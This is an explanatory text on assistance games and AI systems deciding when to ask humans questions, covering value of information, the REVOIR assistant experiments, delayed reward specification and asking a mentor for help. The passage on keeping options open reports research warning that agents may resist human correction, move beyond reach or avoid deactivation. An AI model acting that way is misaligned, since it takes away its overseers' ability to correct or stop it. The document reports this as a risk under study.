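Calculating a question's value was slow because the robot had to make a new plan for each possible answer. In a driving task, the uncertainty method could score a question about 200 times faster. Cohn and colleagues therefore used it to shortlist questions, then chose among those by value. For a single question, this combination did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit.

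### Finding the best question

A robot with a long task chooses among policies rather than three pies, and it could ask about them in countless ways. The calculation is easier if only the reward function is uncertain, because the expected value of a policy is then its value under the average reward function. The robot can therefore make one plan for each answer instead of one for each θ. In the pie example, the average rewards are 5, 3 and 2.

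Other results narrow down the questions worth considering. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, study an online shop that displays a few products. The display is both a menu to buy from and a question, because the shop learns from the customer's choice what to recommend next. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that if customers choose without error, the best menu of a given size is also the choice question with the highest one-step value, so the two purposes don't conflict.

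The proof works by turning any question into a menu that is at least as good. Suppose the robot asks "Blueberry or cherry?", and Alice says "blueberry" if she wants apple. After "blueberry", apple is still the most likely filling, so the robot bakes apple. After "cherry", it bakes cherry. Its expected reward is 7, compared with 5 from a menu of blueberry and cherry. Replacing each option with the pie the robot would bake after hearing it gives a menu of apple and cherry, which also earns 7. Since this works for every question, no choice between two pies can earn more than the best menu, apple and blueberry, which earns 8. The robot expects 5 without asking, so the question "Apple or blueberry?" is worth 8 − 5 = 3.

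Repeating the replacement gives a fast search method, but it can get stuck. It leaves a menu of apple and cherry unchanged, although apple and blueberry would be better. With 506 products, calculating the value of every question took two weeks and finding the best menu took two days, while the replacement method took 0.05 seconds. Building the menu one product at a time took 0.93 seconds, and this method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value. When customers make noisily rational errors, the best menu is only close to the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier bound the difference and report that it is small in practice.

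Cohn and colleagues (2014) extended the result beyond menus. They showed that for any question with k possible answers, some question of the form "Which of these k decisions is best?" is worth at least as much. So a robot with only one question left doesn't need to consider asking about θ directly, such as how much Alice minds burnt pies.

This is no longer true for two questions. Suppose there are four fillings and Alice might rank them in any order. Two comparisons between single pies can rule out only two of the four. But the robot can always find her favourite if it first asks which of two pairs contains it, then asks which pie in that pair she prefers. Cohn and colleagues prove that however many questions the robot can ask, it needs only questions about sets of decisions. They also warn that people may find such questions hard unless the sets match familiar categories, such as fruit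 pies and cream pies.

The same idea works for planning. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) show in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that a robot that asks one multiple-choice question before it plans loses nothing by offering only policies as choices. But a policy covers every situation that could arise, and few people could compare two. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert the best question about policies into one about trajectories, which are single examples of behaviour. Their method can beat earlier ways of choosing trajectories to ask about, especially when people compare only a few.

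### An assistant that weighs asking against acting

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied the value of information to assistants that converse in ordinary language, using a method they call REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). They model the conversation as a conversational assistance game, in which the user makes a request and the two players then take turns. The parameter θ is the user's intent, expressed in words. At each turn the assistant can ask a question or act, for example by giving an answer or carrying out a household task. In some versions acting ends the game, while in others the user then accepts the result or sends a correction.

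The assistant's fixed model of the user turns its problem into a POMDP, but nobody can solve that POMDP exactly when the intents and actions are sentences, so REVOIR looks one step ahead. For example, a user might ask "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or to one of several remakes. A language model proposes up to five possible intents and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into a belief, as a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. The language model then writes five candidate questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under each intent. For every simulated reply, REVOIR updates the belief and estimates how good the assistant's next answer would be.

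The value of asking is the expected value of acting after the reply, minus the costs of the question and the reply. The value of acting is the action's expected immediate reward minus the action's cost. If the user can send corrections, REVOIR adds to the value of acting what the assistant could expect to gain after a correction, minus the cost of writing it. The assistant asks if asking has the higher value.

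Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the term "value of information" for the expected value after the reply, without subtracting the value of acting now. In their usage, "Which filling?" would have a value of 10 instead of 5, and the question about house paint would have a value of 5 instead of 0. The assistant makes the same decision under either definition, because under theirs it subtracts the value of acting now when it compares asking with acting.

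If the user can correct a wrong answer, it may be better for the assistant to answer at once than to ask a question first. Suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.7 and the 1994 remake 0.3, and the right answer is worth 1. A question and its reply together reduce the reward by 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9. If the assistant's answer is final, it should ask, because naming the 1947 actor is worth only 0.7. If the user can correct the answer, and a correction also reduces the reward by 0.1, the assistant should answer at once, because that is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Answering is better here because the user has to make a correction only when the assistant is wrong. Asking becomes the better choice only if a correction reduces the reward by more than a third.

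A language model cannot compare all possible answers, which weakens the guarantee that information never hurts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive a replacement guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each answer the model writes has at least an 80% chance of being within 0.05 of the best. If the model writes only one answer, that answer may fall short of the best by as much as 0.24 on average, so a question is certain to help only if it improves the best possible answer by more than 0.24. If the model writes three answers and can pick the best of them, this threshold drops to about 0.06.

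### Tests on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible intents. One language model played the user and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. REVOIR penalised only messages that exceeded a word budget, and penalised longer ones more. The alternatives included ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action; a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain instead of reward; and a method that asked questions until its belief was concentrated enough. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with the smallest and largest word budgets.

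| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Certainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
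| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |

An assistant that saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so perfect knowledge of the intent and the facts would add about 0.12 to the score from answering at once. With two questions, REVOIR gained about a third of that. On this model, its main advantage over ReAct was that it needed fewer questions. On two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than every version of ReAct when the answer was final.

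The information-gain version kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. With the large budget, it asked nine questions and scored lower than REVOIR, which asked between five and six. When users could send corrections, REVOIR cut its questions by more than half at that budget, while ReAct and the certainty-threshold method asked more than before.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each step under ReAct. With more reasoning, it asked for fewer clarifications, and above the "low" setting it asked for very few. Its answers improved only slightly and not consistently. The researchers suggest that the model spent the extra effort on composing a better answer, not on considering whether it had understood the question. They saw similar trends in other models, though all of those were small.

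One result went against REVOIR. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, with some reasoning, than with any method that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so covering every intent worked as a hedge, much like making 50 of each item in the office-supplies example. A user who has to read the list might prefer a short question.

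Human annotators read logged conversations to check the simulated user's judgments of whether answers were satisfactory. They agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Of the ten rejected answers that the annotators accepted, six conflicted with the intended meaning. A real person can evidently accept a wrong answer without noticing, and so not correct it. This weakens the case for acting first when errors are hard to spot.

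### Tests on household tasks

In the ADAPT benchmark, an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR asked all its questions before cooking, while the other methods could also ask while cooking. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
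|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When given user profiles as examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for familiar users and 56.0% for new ones. The examples included the familiar users' own profiles, so the figure for new users is fairer. The fine-tuned assistant, which had trained on familiar users, reached about 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

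The rule for asking cannot explain the whole improvement. An assistant that uses 22 answers well should not do worse than one with two, so REVOIR must also have used its answers better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version with the same rule that kept a belief over six complete preference profiles instead of a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, this version asked about as many questions as REVOIR but satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. The representation of the assistant's belief therefore mattered at least as much as the rule for asking.

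REVOIR also seems to have stopped asking questions early. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point of satisfied preferences, yet it usually stopped after two. It estimated that a third question would gain almost nothing, although an assistant that knew the preferences did 7 to 10 points better. One-step lookahead may be part of the reason. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list it as a limitation, along with the lack of tests in which real users converse with the assistant. They tried a simulated user who evaded one question in five with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's model of the user did not allow for. REVOIR's final answers on CondAmbigQA were still the best with both Llama models.

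## When to ask: before acting or along the way

In the household test, REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking. Systems that ask first are easier to build, because one part can find out what the person wants and another can then do it. But a robot that asks only at the start cannot ask about anything that comes up later, and it has to begin with questions even when nobody is there to answer them.

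### Asking first

In reward learning, one module first forms a belief about what the human wants, and another then acts on it. In active reward learning, the first module can ask questions as well as observe. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has the same structure without the questions: the person demonstrates a whole task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the robot later does the task alone.

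These terms describe what a system does, not how its developers trained it. Shah pointed out on TalkRL that training on human feedback can produce either a system that settles the goal before it acts or one that keeps learning while it acts.

In an assistance problem, the robot can mix questions and physical actions in any order. A two-phase communicative assistance problem puts all the questions first. In the first phase, the robot can only ask questions, and the human's replies change neither the world nor the reward. In the second, the robot can only act physically, and the human's actions don't depend on θ. Shah and colleagues showed that this restricted problem is equivalent to active reward learning.

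In an active reward learning problem, the robot may ask n questions and must then act in some environment. We can turn this into an assistance problem by adding a step counter to the state. For the first n steps, the robot can only ask questions, the environment does not change, and the human's policy is the response model. After that, the robot can only take physical actions, and the human always takes the null action. Any way of choosing questions and then acting on the resulting belief is now a single policy with the same expected reward as before.

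In the other direction, we cut a two-phase assistance problem at the boundary between its phases. The human's policy in the first phase becomes the response model, and the second phase becomes an ordinary environment to act in. The cut loses nothing because the questions are communicative, so the state in which the second phase begins doesn't depend on what the robot asked. Only the belief b carries over. This belief can't change during the second phase, since no more evidence arrives, so the robot can plan with the average reward function

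R_b(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

as if it were certain of it.

The argument fails if Alice's behaviour in the second phase reveals something about θ. The robot's best policy would then be to watch her and adjust, but a module that plans with R_b does not account for any further learning.

The equivalence also concerns the best performance a robot can achieve in each problem. To achieve it, the first module has to choose questions by how much the answers will help in the second phase. If it maximises information gain instead, the robot may ask about house paint when its task is to bake a pie, and it will then do equally badly under both descriptions.

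### What an ask-first robot misses

Suppose Alice gets home during the second step, as she did in the earlier example, and the reward arrives when the filling goes in.

| Plan | Filling goes in | Expected reward, γ = 1 | Expected reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, add apple | Step 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, make the crust, add her filling | Step 6 | 10 | 5.9 |
| Make the crust, wait for Alice, ask, add her filling | Step 5 | 10 | 6.6 |

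A robot that must finish asking before it acts can follow only the first two plans. The third plan is one step faster than the second, which matters little if Alice is patient. But if she has to eat at step 5, the second plan produces no pie, so the best the ask-first robot can do is make an apple pie worth 5 on average. The third plan still earns 10 when γ is 1.

The third plan works because the crust suits every pie. If cherry pies needed a chocolate crust, the robot would have to weigh the risk of making the wrong crust against the time saved by starting early.

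Shah's second example concerns questions about unlikely situations. A new household robot asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. It then asks what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. It would learn something about θ from all three answers. The robot can recognise that the third question wastes her time only by predicting which situations it will meet, and in a system with two modules, only the planning module makes such predictions.

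An ask-first robot that valued its questions correctly would not ask about the aliens either, but it also can't ask later. Suppose a hundred different mishaps each have a 1% chance of happening this year. In each of them, Alice's answer would raise the reward by 5 and asking would lower it by 1. Before a mishap happens, an answer about it is worth only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 on average, so the ask-first robot should ask nothing, and it will have to guess when the oven breaks. Asking all hundred questions in advance would lower the reward by 100 and raise it by only 5 on average. A robot that can ask along the way waits until a mishap happens, about once a year on average, and then gains 5 − 1 = 4 by asking.

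A robot should ask about some rare situations in advance, because it will have no time to ask when they arise. For example, it should ask what to save first in a fire if the stakes are high enough to outweigh the low probability of a fire.

A robot can also learn from what the person does while it is helping her. Shah noted that a reward learner could watch Alice bake an entire cake and help her with the next one, whereas an assistant can start helping with the first. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) measured how much effort this can save. In its experiment, an agent called the prime knew which class of objects was worth collecting, and a helper did not. Alone, the prime took an average of 29.48 actions per game and earned a reward of 5.99, out of an expected maximum of 10. With the helper, it took 3.98 actions and the reward rose to 9.29. If the first object to appear was a good one,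 the prime collected it, and otherwise it stood still. The helper learned the right class from either response and did most of the remaining work, even crossing the grid to collect good objects that lay right next to the prime. These signals emerged during training, so a person who stood still might not be signaling anything.

### Taking turns

In what Shah and colleagues called interactive reward learning, the robot keeps the two modules and alternates between them, for example with ten steps of reward learning, then ten steps of acting, and so on. Shah told TalkRL that this doesn't work, and that they had included it mainly because people often suggested it.

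Suppose Alice gets home at step 15. During the first ten steps, the robot asks questions that nobody hears. It makes the crust at step 11 and fills it with apple at step 12, so the pie is already finished when the next learning block starts at step 21. The robot doesn't wait for Alice because its planning module plans as if the robot's current belief will never change. Under that belief, an apple pie is worth 5 and an empty crust is worth nothing, no matter how long the robot keeps it.

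Changing the length of the blocks doesn't solve the problem. With blocks of one step, the robot makes the crust at step 2 and adds the apple at step 4. With very long blocks, it may reach Alice in time, but it does no useful work until the block ends. The planning module needs a forecast of the learning module's results to wait at the right moment, and the learning module needs the planning module's planned actions to ask the right question. Once they share this information, the two modules are in effect a single planner.

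Alternation does have some advantages over asking only once. The robot can correct mistakes that it can still undo, and it can ask about a surprise that lasts until the next learning block. Other methods drop the fixed schedule. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* describes one that decides during operation when a question is worth asking and aims to ask few. A robot using such a method still needs to plan for later answers if it is to make the crust and leave it empty.

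### How long to wait

Suppose now that the crust is ready and only the filling is missing. Adding apple at once earns 5. If the robot knows that Alice's answer will let it serve the right pie in k steps, waiting earns

10γᵏ.

With γ = 0.9, waiting six steps is worth 5.3 and waiting seven is worth 4.8, so the robot should wait at most six. With γ = 0.99, it should wait at most 68. The limit also depends on how good the robot's guess is. If apple had a probability of 0.8, adding it at once would earn 8, and with γ = 0.9 the robot should wait at most two steps.

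Usually the robot doesn't know when the answer will come. Turner and colleagues study this case in their delayed-specification game, in which the human reveals the complete reward function at a random time. Once the robot knows the reward, it should follow the best policy for it, so the remaining question is what to do until then. They compare the waiting robot to an Uber driver without a passenger, who drives to a spot close to many likely pickups.

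Their main theorem answers it for the case where the reward function arrives with the same probability p at every step. The robot should act as if it were in an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s; θ)] + p · E[V*(s; θ)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s; θ) is the most that a robot could earn from state s onwards if it knew θ, and both averages are over the robot's belief.

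The formula can be derived one step at a time. At step i, counting from zero, the robot is still waiting with probability (1 − p)ⁱ, and multiplying this by the ordinary discount γⁱ gives the new discount. If the robot is then in state s, with probability 1 − p it hears nothing and collects the reward of s, which averages to the first expectation. With probability p it learns θ and switches to the best policy, and its rewards from then on average to the second expectation. Adding up all the steps gives the total that the robot should maximise.

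In the pie example, suppose that finishing the pie with the right filling gives a single reward of 10. An empty crust gives no reward, but a robot that knew θ could finish the right pie one step later, so the crust's mean optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A finished apple pie is worth 5 on average, whether or not the robot then learns what Alice wanted. If p = 0.2, keeping the crust empty earns 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 per step, with a discount factor of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The total is 1.8 ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 6.4, which is more than 5, so the robot should wait. If p = 0.05, the total is only 3.1, so the robot should add apple.

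Waiting is better whenever p is above 1/9, which means the average wait is less than nine steps. The limit was six steps when the robot knew the arrival time. The robot can accept a longer average wait when the arrival time is random because, with discounting, the value gained when the answer comes early is greater than the value lost when it comes late.

Turner and colleagues consider a constant p a sensible default. If the robot knows only that the answer takes t steps on average, setting p = 1/t gives the distribution of arrival times with the highest entropy, and so adds the fewest assumptions. A constant p also makes the robot's decision independent of how long it has waited. But a constant p may be wrong for Alice. If she usually gets home by seven and it is now nine, she has probably gone out for the evening, and the robot should lower p and perhaps start on the apple pie.

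The theorem makes the problem much easier to solve, because it replaces a POMDP with an ordinary MDP. It does this by simplifying the human, and it leaves the robot no questions to choose. But the calculation can still give the value of a question meant to bring an answer sooner. If p is 0.05, the robot's best option is to bake apple, for an expected reward of 5. If a text message to Alice would raise p to 0.2, the expected reward would rise to 6.4, so the message is worth sending if sending it subtracts less than 1.4 from the reward.

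### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues also proved a result that holds for any distribution of the answer's arrival time. The value of a policy splits into the average reward the robot collects before it learns θ and the robot's ability, once it learns θ, to do well under the true reward function. They call this ability power. Only the average reward matters if the answer never comes, and only power matters if γ = 1, when delay does not reduce the value of a reward.

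This gives a robot a reason to avoid side effects even if nobody has listed them. A robot that breaks furniture while crossing a room reduces what it could achieve under many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues rewrite their solution as the average reward minus a penalty for ability lost relative to doing nothing. The penalty's weight is p ÷ (1 − p), which is about 0.11 if p = 0.1 and 1 if p = 0.5. The sooner the robot expects to learn what the human wants, the more it should care about remaining able to do it.

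Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has a similar penalty, which measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve randomly generated goals. In two small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues compared an AUP agent with one that simply pursued a visible target. In the first world, taking the direct route meant pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. In the second, the agent could bump into a person pacing across its path. After each agent had acted for ten steps, the experimenters calculated how well it could do from there under reward functions it had never seen.

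| True reward function | Crate world | Pacing person world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random ones: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random ones: average lead of AUP | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the target without the side effect: lead of AUP | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite: lead of AUP | −2 | −20 |

For scale, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 250 at the discount factor in these tests. The AUP agent therefore gained a great deal when the side effect mattered and lost little when the true goal was the reverse. Turner and colleagues expected the large leads, since AUP's designers had built it to pass exactly these cases, but could not explain why the random rewards gave such different results in the two worlds. The experiment tests AUP, not the policy from the theorem. It supports using the delayed reward to score an agent's caution, but Turner and colleagues have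 not shown that AUP solves their game.

A robot that keeps its options open may also cause harm. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares its environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or might wander so far to gain options that people can't easily reach it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of situations most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation. A real robot might be able to interfere with the human's message, but the robot in the delayed-specification game can't, because the message's arrival time is independent of everything it does. The robot's options also differ from Alice's. If it buys all the fruit in town, it is ready for any pie she could name, but her neighbours have no fruit to bake with.

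### When a mistake cannot be undone

The examples so far assume that the robot knows what its actions do. Without this knowledge, an irreversible mistake is much harder to avoid. In a minimal example from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), an agent has two actions. One always earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by trying an action, and any rule it follows does badly in at least one of them.

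Kosoy calls the dead-end state a trap. Most learning methods with proven guarantees either assume that there are no traps or let the agent restart after falling into one. An agent that explores at random eventually enters every trap it meets. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can instead let an advisor make a single decision, watch what the advisor does, and continue from there. Delegating is a physical action by the earlier definition, because the advisor's move changes the environment.

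Kosoy's advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. It may otherwise be a poor guide, for example by choosing at random among safe actions, so an agent that always delegated could do badly. Kosoy's agent samples one of its hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. If so, the action must be safe and the agent takes it; otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

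The guarantee bounds the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, and the number of times it delegates. As a share of the total reward, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^¼, while the delegation bound grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^−¼. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the delegation bound rises tenfold. The proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, with the true hypothesis among them. With a hundred times as many hypotheses, both bounds become about a thousand times larger.

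Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of hypotheses. In their model, the payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of avoiding it at every step is the product of the payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand steps. The total risk therefore has to approach zero, whereas learning theory usually aims only to make the average mistake small. The agent never observes its payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

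They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, there are environments in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides all possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks about 1,000 of them over a million steps. In the rest it can only guess, and half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

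The positive result needs further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. Another, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to predict the mentor, partly by asking at random moments. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the predicted action, and otherwise follows its prediction. Under these assumptions, as the number of steps T grows, the agent becomes as safe as the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

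But that share may fall very slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its upper bound is proportional to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With one dimension, the agent needs 64 times as many steps to halve the bound. With ten dimensions, it needs 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, times as many. An actual agent may do better than this worst case, but for complicated tasks the bound guarantees little reduction in how much the mentor has to supervise.

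A useful robot also has to do more than avoid catastrophe, which it might do perfectly by staying switched off. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reward in general. It proves that an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor while asking less and less often, even in an environment with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no second attempts. The paper defines regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts independently. This matters because some earlier definitions count an agent as successful if it falls into a trap and then does as well as possible from there.

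Plaut and colleagues accept an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that their agent will do about as well as that mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to do better. Plaut and colleagues' agent also has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. They give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3.1 mm spot normally carries about the same risk as a 3 mm one, so the agent can transfer what it learned. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat two very different cases as alike.

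Instead of weighing the value of information, these agents ask when a situation is new to them, whatever is at stake. A kitchen robot of this kind might call Alice about an unusual jar of cinnamon. The advantage of this rule is that it requires no prior over reward functions and no estimate of how bad a mistake would be. That makes it reasonable for a surgical robot with a doctor standing by, but a robot making pies would probably ask too many questions.

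### A robot that learned when to ask

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé III (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information from Humans*, trained an agent to decide when it needed help. The agent moved through simulated houses in search of an object, such as a mug in a kitchen, and succeeded only if it reached the exact location that a simulated human had in mind. At each step it could move, declare that it had arrived, or request one of three things: a description of where it was, a better description of the goal, or an easier goal roughly halfway along the shortest route. Each request carried a fixed penalty, and the agent learned through reinforcement how much each kind of request helped in different circumstances.

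In houses it had not seen before, asking for help raised the agent's success rate by up to seven times compared with working alone. It also did better than an agent with perfect perception and a full description of the goal, because it could ask for intermediate goals. The researchers did not compare it with an agent that had to ask all its questions at the start, but two of its three requests would have been of little use at that point. For example, an agent that fails to recognise the living room halfway through its search could not have asked for a description of that room before setting out.

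The simulated helper was always available and knew the agent's position, the goal and the best route between them. The sevenfold improvement therefore came from nearly ideal help, and a person giving directions from memory would probably help less.

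## When the human's answers are chosen too

The simulated helper in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment answered every request by a fixed rule, as the human in an assistance problem always does. A real person can choose how to answer. Her best choice depends on how the robot will interpret her answer, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she chooses. The meaning of her answer therefore depends on both policies.

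### Three pies and two signals

Suppose Alice can't speak to the robot, but she can ring a kitchen bell once or twice. Neither signal has a preset meaning. The robot's belief is again 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry, and the right pie is worth 10. Alice has 2³ = 8 ways to assign signals to wishes and the robot has 3² = 9 ways to assign pies to signals, so there are 72 pairs of policies. Four of them show what can happen.

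| Alice's policy | Robot's policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Once for apple, twice for the others | Apple after one ring, blueberry after two | 8 |
| Once for apple or blueberry, twice for cherry | Apple after one ring, cherry after two | 7 |
| Once for every pie | Apple, whatever it hears | 5 |
| Once for apple, twice for the others | Blueberry after one ring, apple after two | 0 |

No pair of policies earns more than 8, because two signals can lead to at most two different pies. But the first three rows are all equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In the second row, when Alice wants blueberry, she gets the wrong pie however she rings. Two rings always mean cherry, so the robot is right to bake cherry when it hears them. In the third row, Alice rings the same way for every pie, so the robot has no reason to listen, and because it doesn't listen,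 she has no reason to ring differently.

The last row is not an equilibrium, because the robot has the right code but reads it backwards, and either player could fix this by swapping the two signals. If both players notice the failure and swap, every pie will be wrong again.

An optimal pair of policies can therefore fail with a real person, as in the earlier example with three spoken words. Four of the 72 pairs here earn 8. If the robot thinks she follows its version of the code with probability q and the reverse otherwise, listening earns 8q and ignoring the bell earns 5, so it should listen only if q is above 0.625. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) acknowledges the same difficulty in its solution, since two human actions and two robot interpretations can form more than one stable pattern.

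### A human who teaches

Much of the earlier work on learning from demonstrations assumes that the person behaves as she would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that she can often do better. If the human maximises only her own immediate reward, the robot's best response is to infer θ by inverse reinforcement learning and act on its average estimate. In some games, the human's best response to that robot differs from the behaviour the robot assumed.

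The office-supplies example is such a game. When the human considers only her own turn, the robot can infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5. If every θ is equally likely at first, the robot's average estimate is then 0.25. Under the best pair of policies, the robot can infer from the same choice that θ is below 41/92, and the average is about 0.22. The total reward rises only from 69 to about 69.3 on average, so the example proves that teaching can help but gives no reason to think it helps much.

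Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot started from a random cell and drove itself. The reward depended on how close the robot was to certain landmarks. The "expert" human drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The "instructive" human gave up some reward to make the demonstration more representative of the true reward function. In their illustrated example, she visited both good areas.

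The experiment tested 500 reward functions with 3 landmarks and with 10. In both cases, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly less lost reward and more accurate estimates of the reward function. The robot used the same standard inference method for both kinds of demonstration, so it did not take into account that it was being taught. A second test varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it expects perfect behaviour, a teacher has few ways to show it which reward is correct, because many different rewards have the same optimal route.

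A human who chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them is *pedagogic*. A *pragmatic* robot expects this and interprets her actions accordingly, while a *literal* robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained artificial pedagogic teachers and pragmatic learners. Combining the two made goals less ambiguous and learning faster, especially when the teacher gave few demonstrations.

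*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a version of a cooking game in which a human and a robot prepare ingredients for either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot starts with the meat. A human who acts as if alone picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs, so choosing bread is only weak evidence that she wants a sandwich. She would choose it half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for soup, so a robot that began at 50% for each recipe would be only 60% sure of the sandwich after seeing her choose bread. A pedagogic human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes her turn, but the pragmatic robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

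The pedagogic pair made the right dish every time, while the literal robot and its human failed in up to half the games. Hadfield-Menell then tested mismatched pairs on a game with four recipes, averaging over robots trained with different assumptions. Pairs whose human taught made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the human made random errors. Pairs whose human did not teach succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% when the human made random errors. All the humans were simulated, and nobody has shown that real cooks would think to stand still to signal that they want a sandwich.

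### A human who is still learning

So far Alice has always known what she wants, but Hadfield-Menell describes a person who doesn't yet know whether she prefers coffee or tea. The right drink gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and making it herself reduces her reward by 0.1. A robot that watches her first choice and makes the same drink every day afterwards gets an average reward of 0.5 a day, because that choice was a guess. The robot should instead make her a drink on the first day, so that she can find out whether she likes it, and let her choose on the second. From the third day on, it can make the right drink and get a reward of 1 each day.

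*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a larger version of this problem. The human has four options, each with its own unknown probability of success. In each of 50 rounds, she suggests an option, the robot decides which one to use, and she sees whether it succeeded. The robot never sees the result, so it has to learn from her suggestions.

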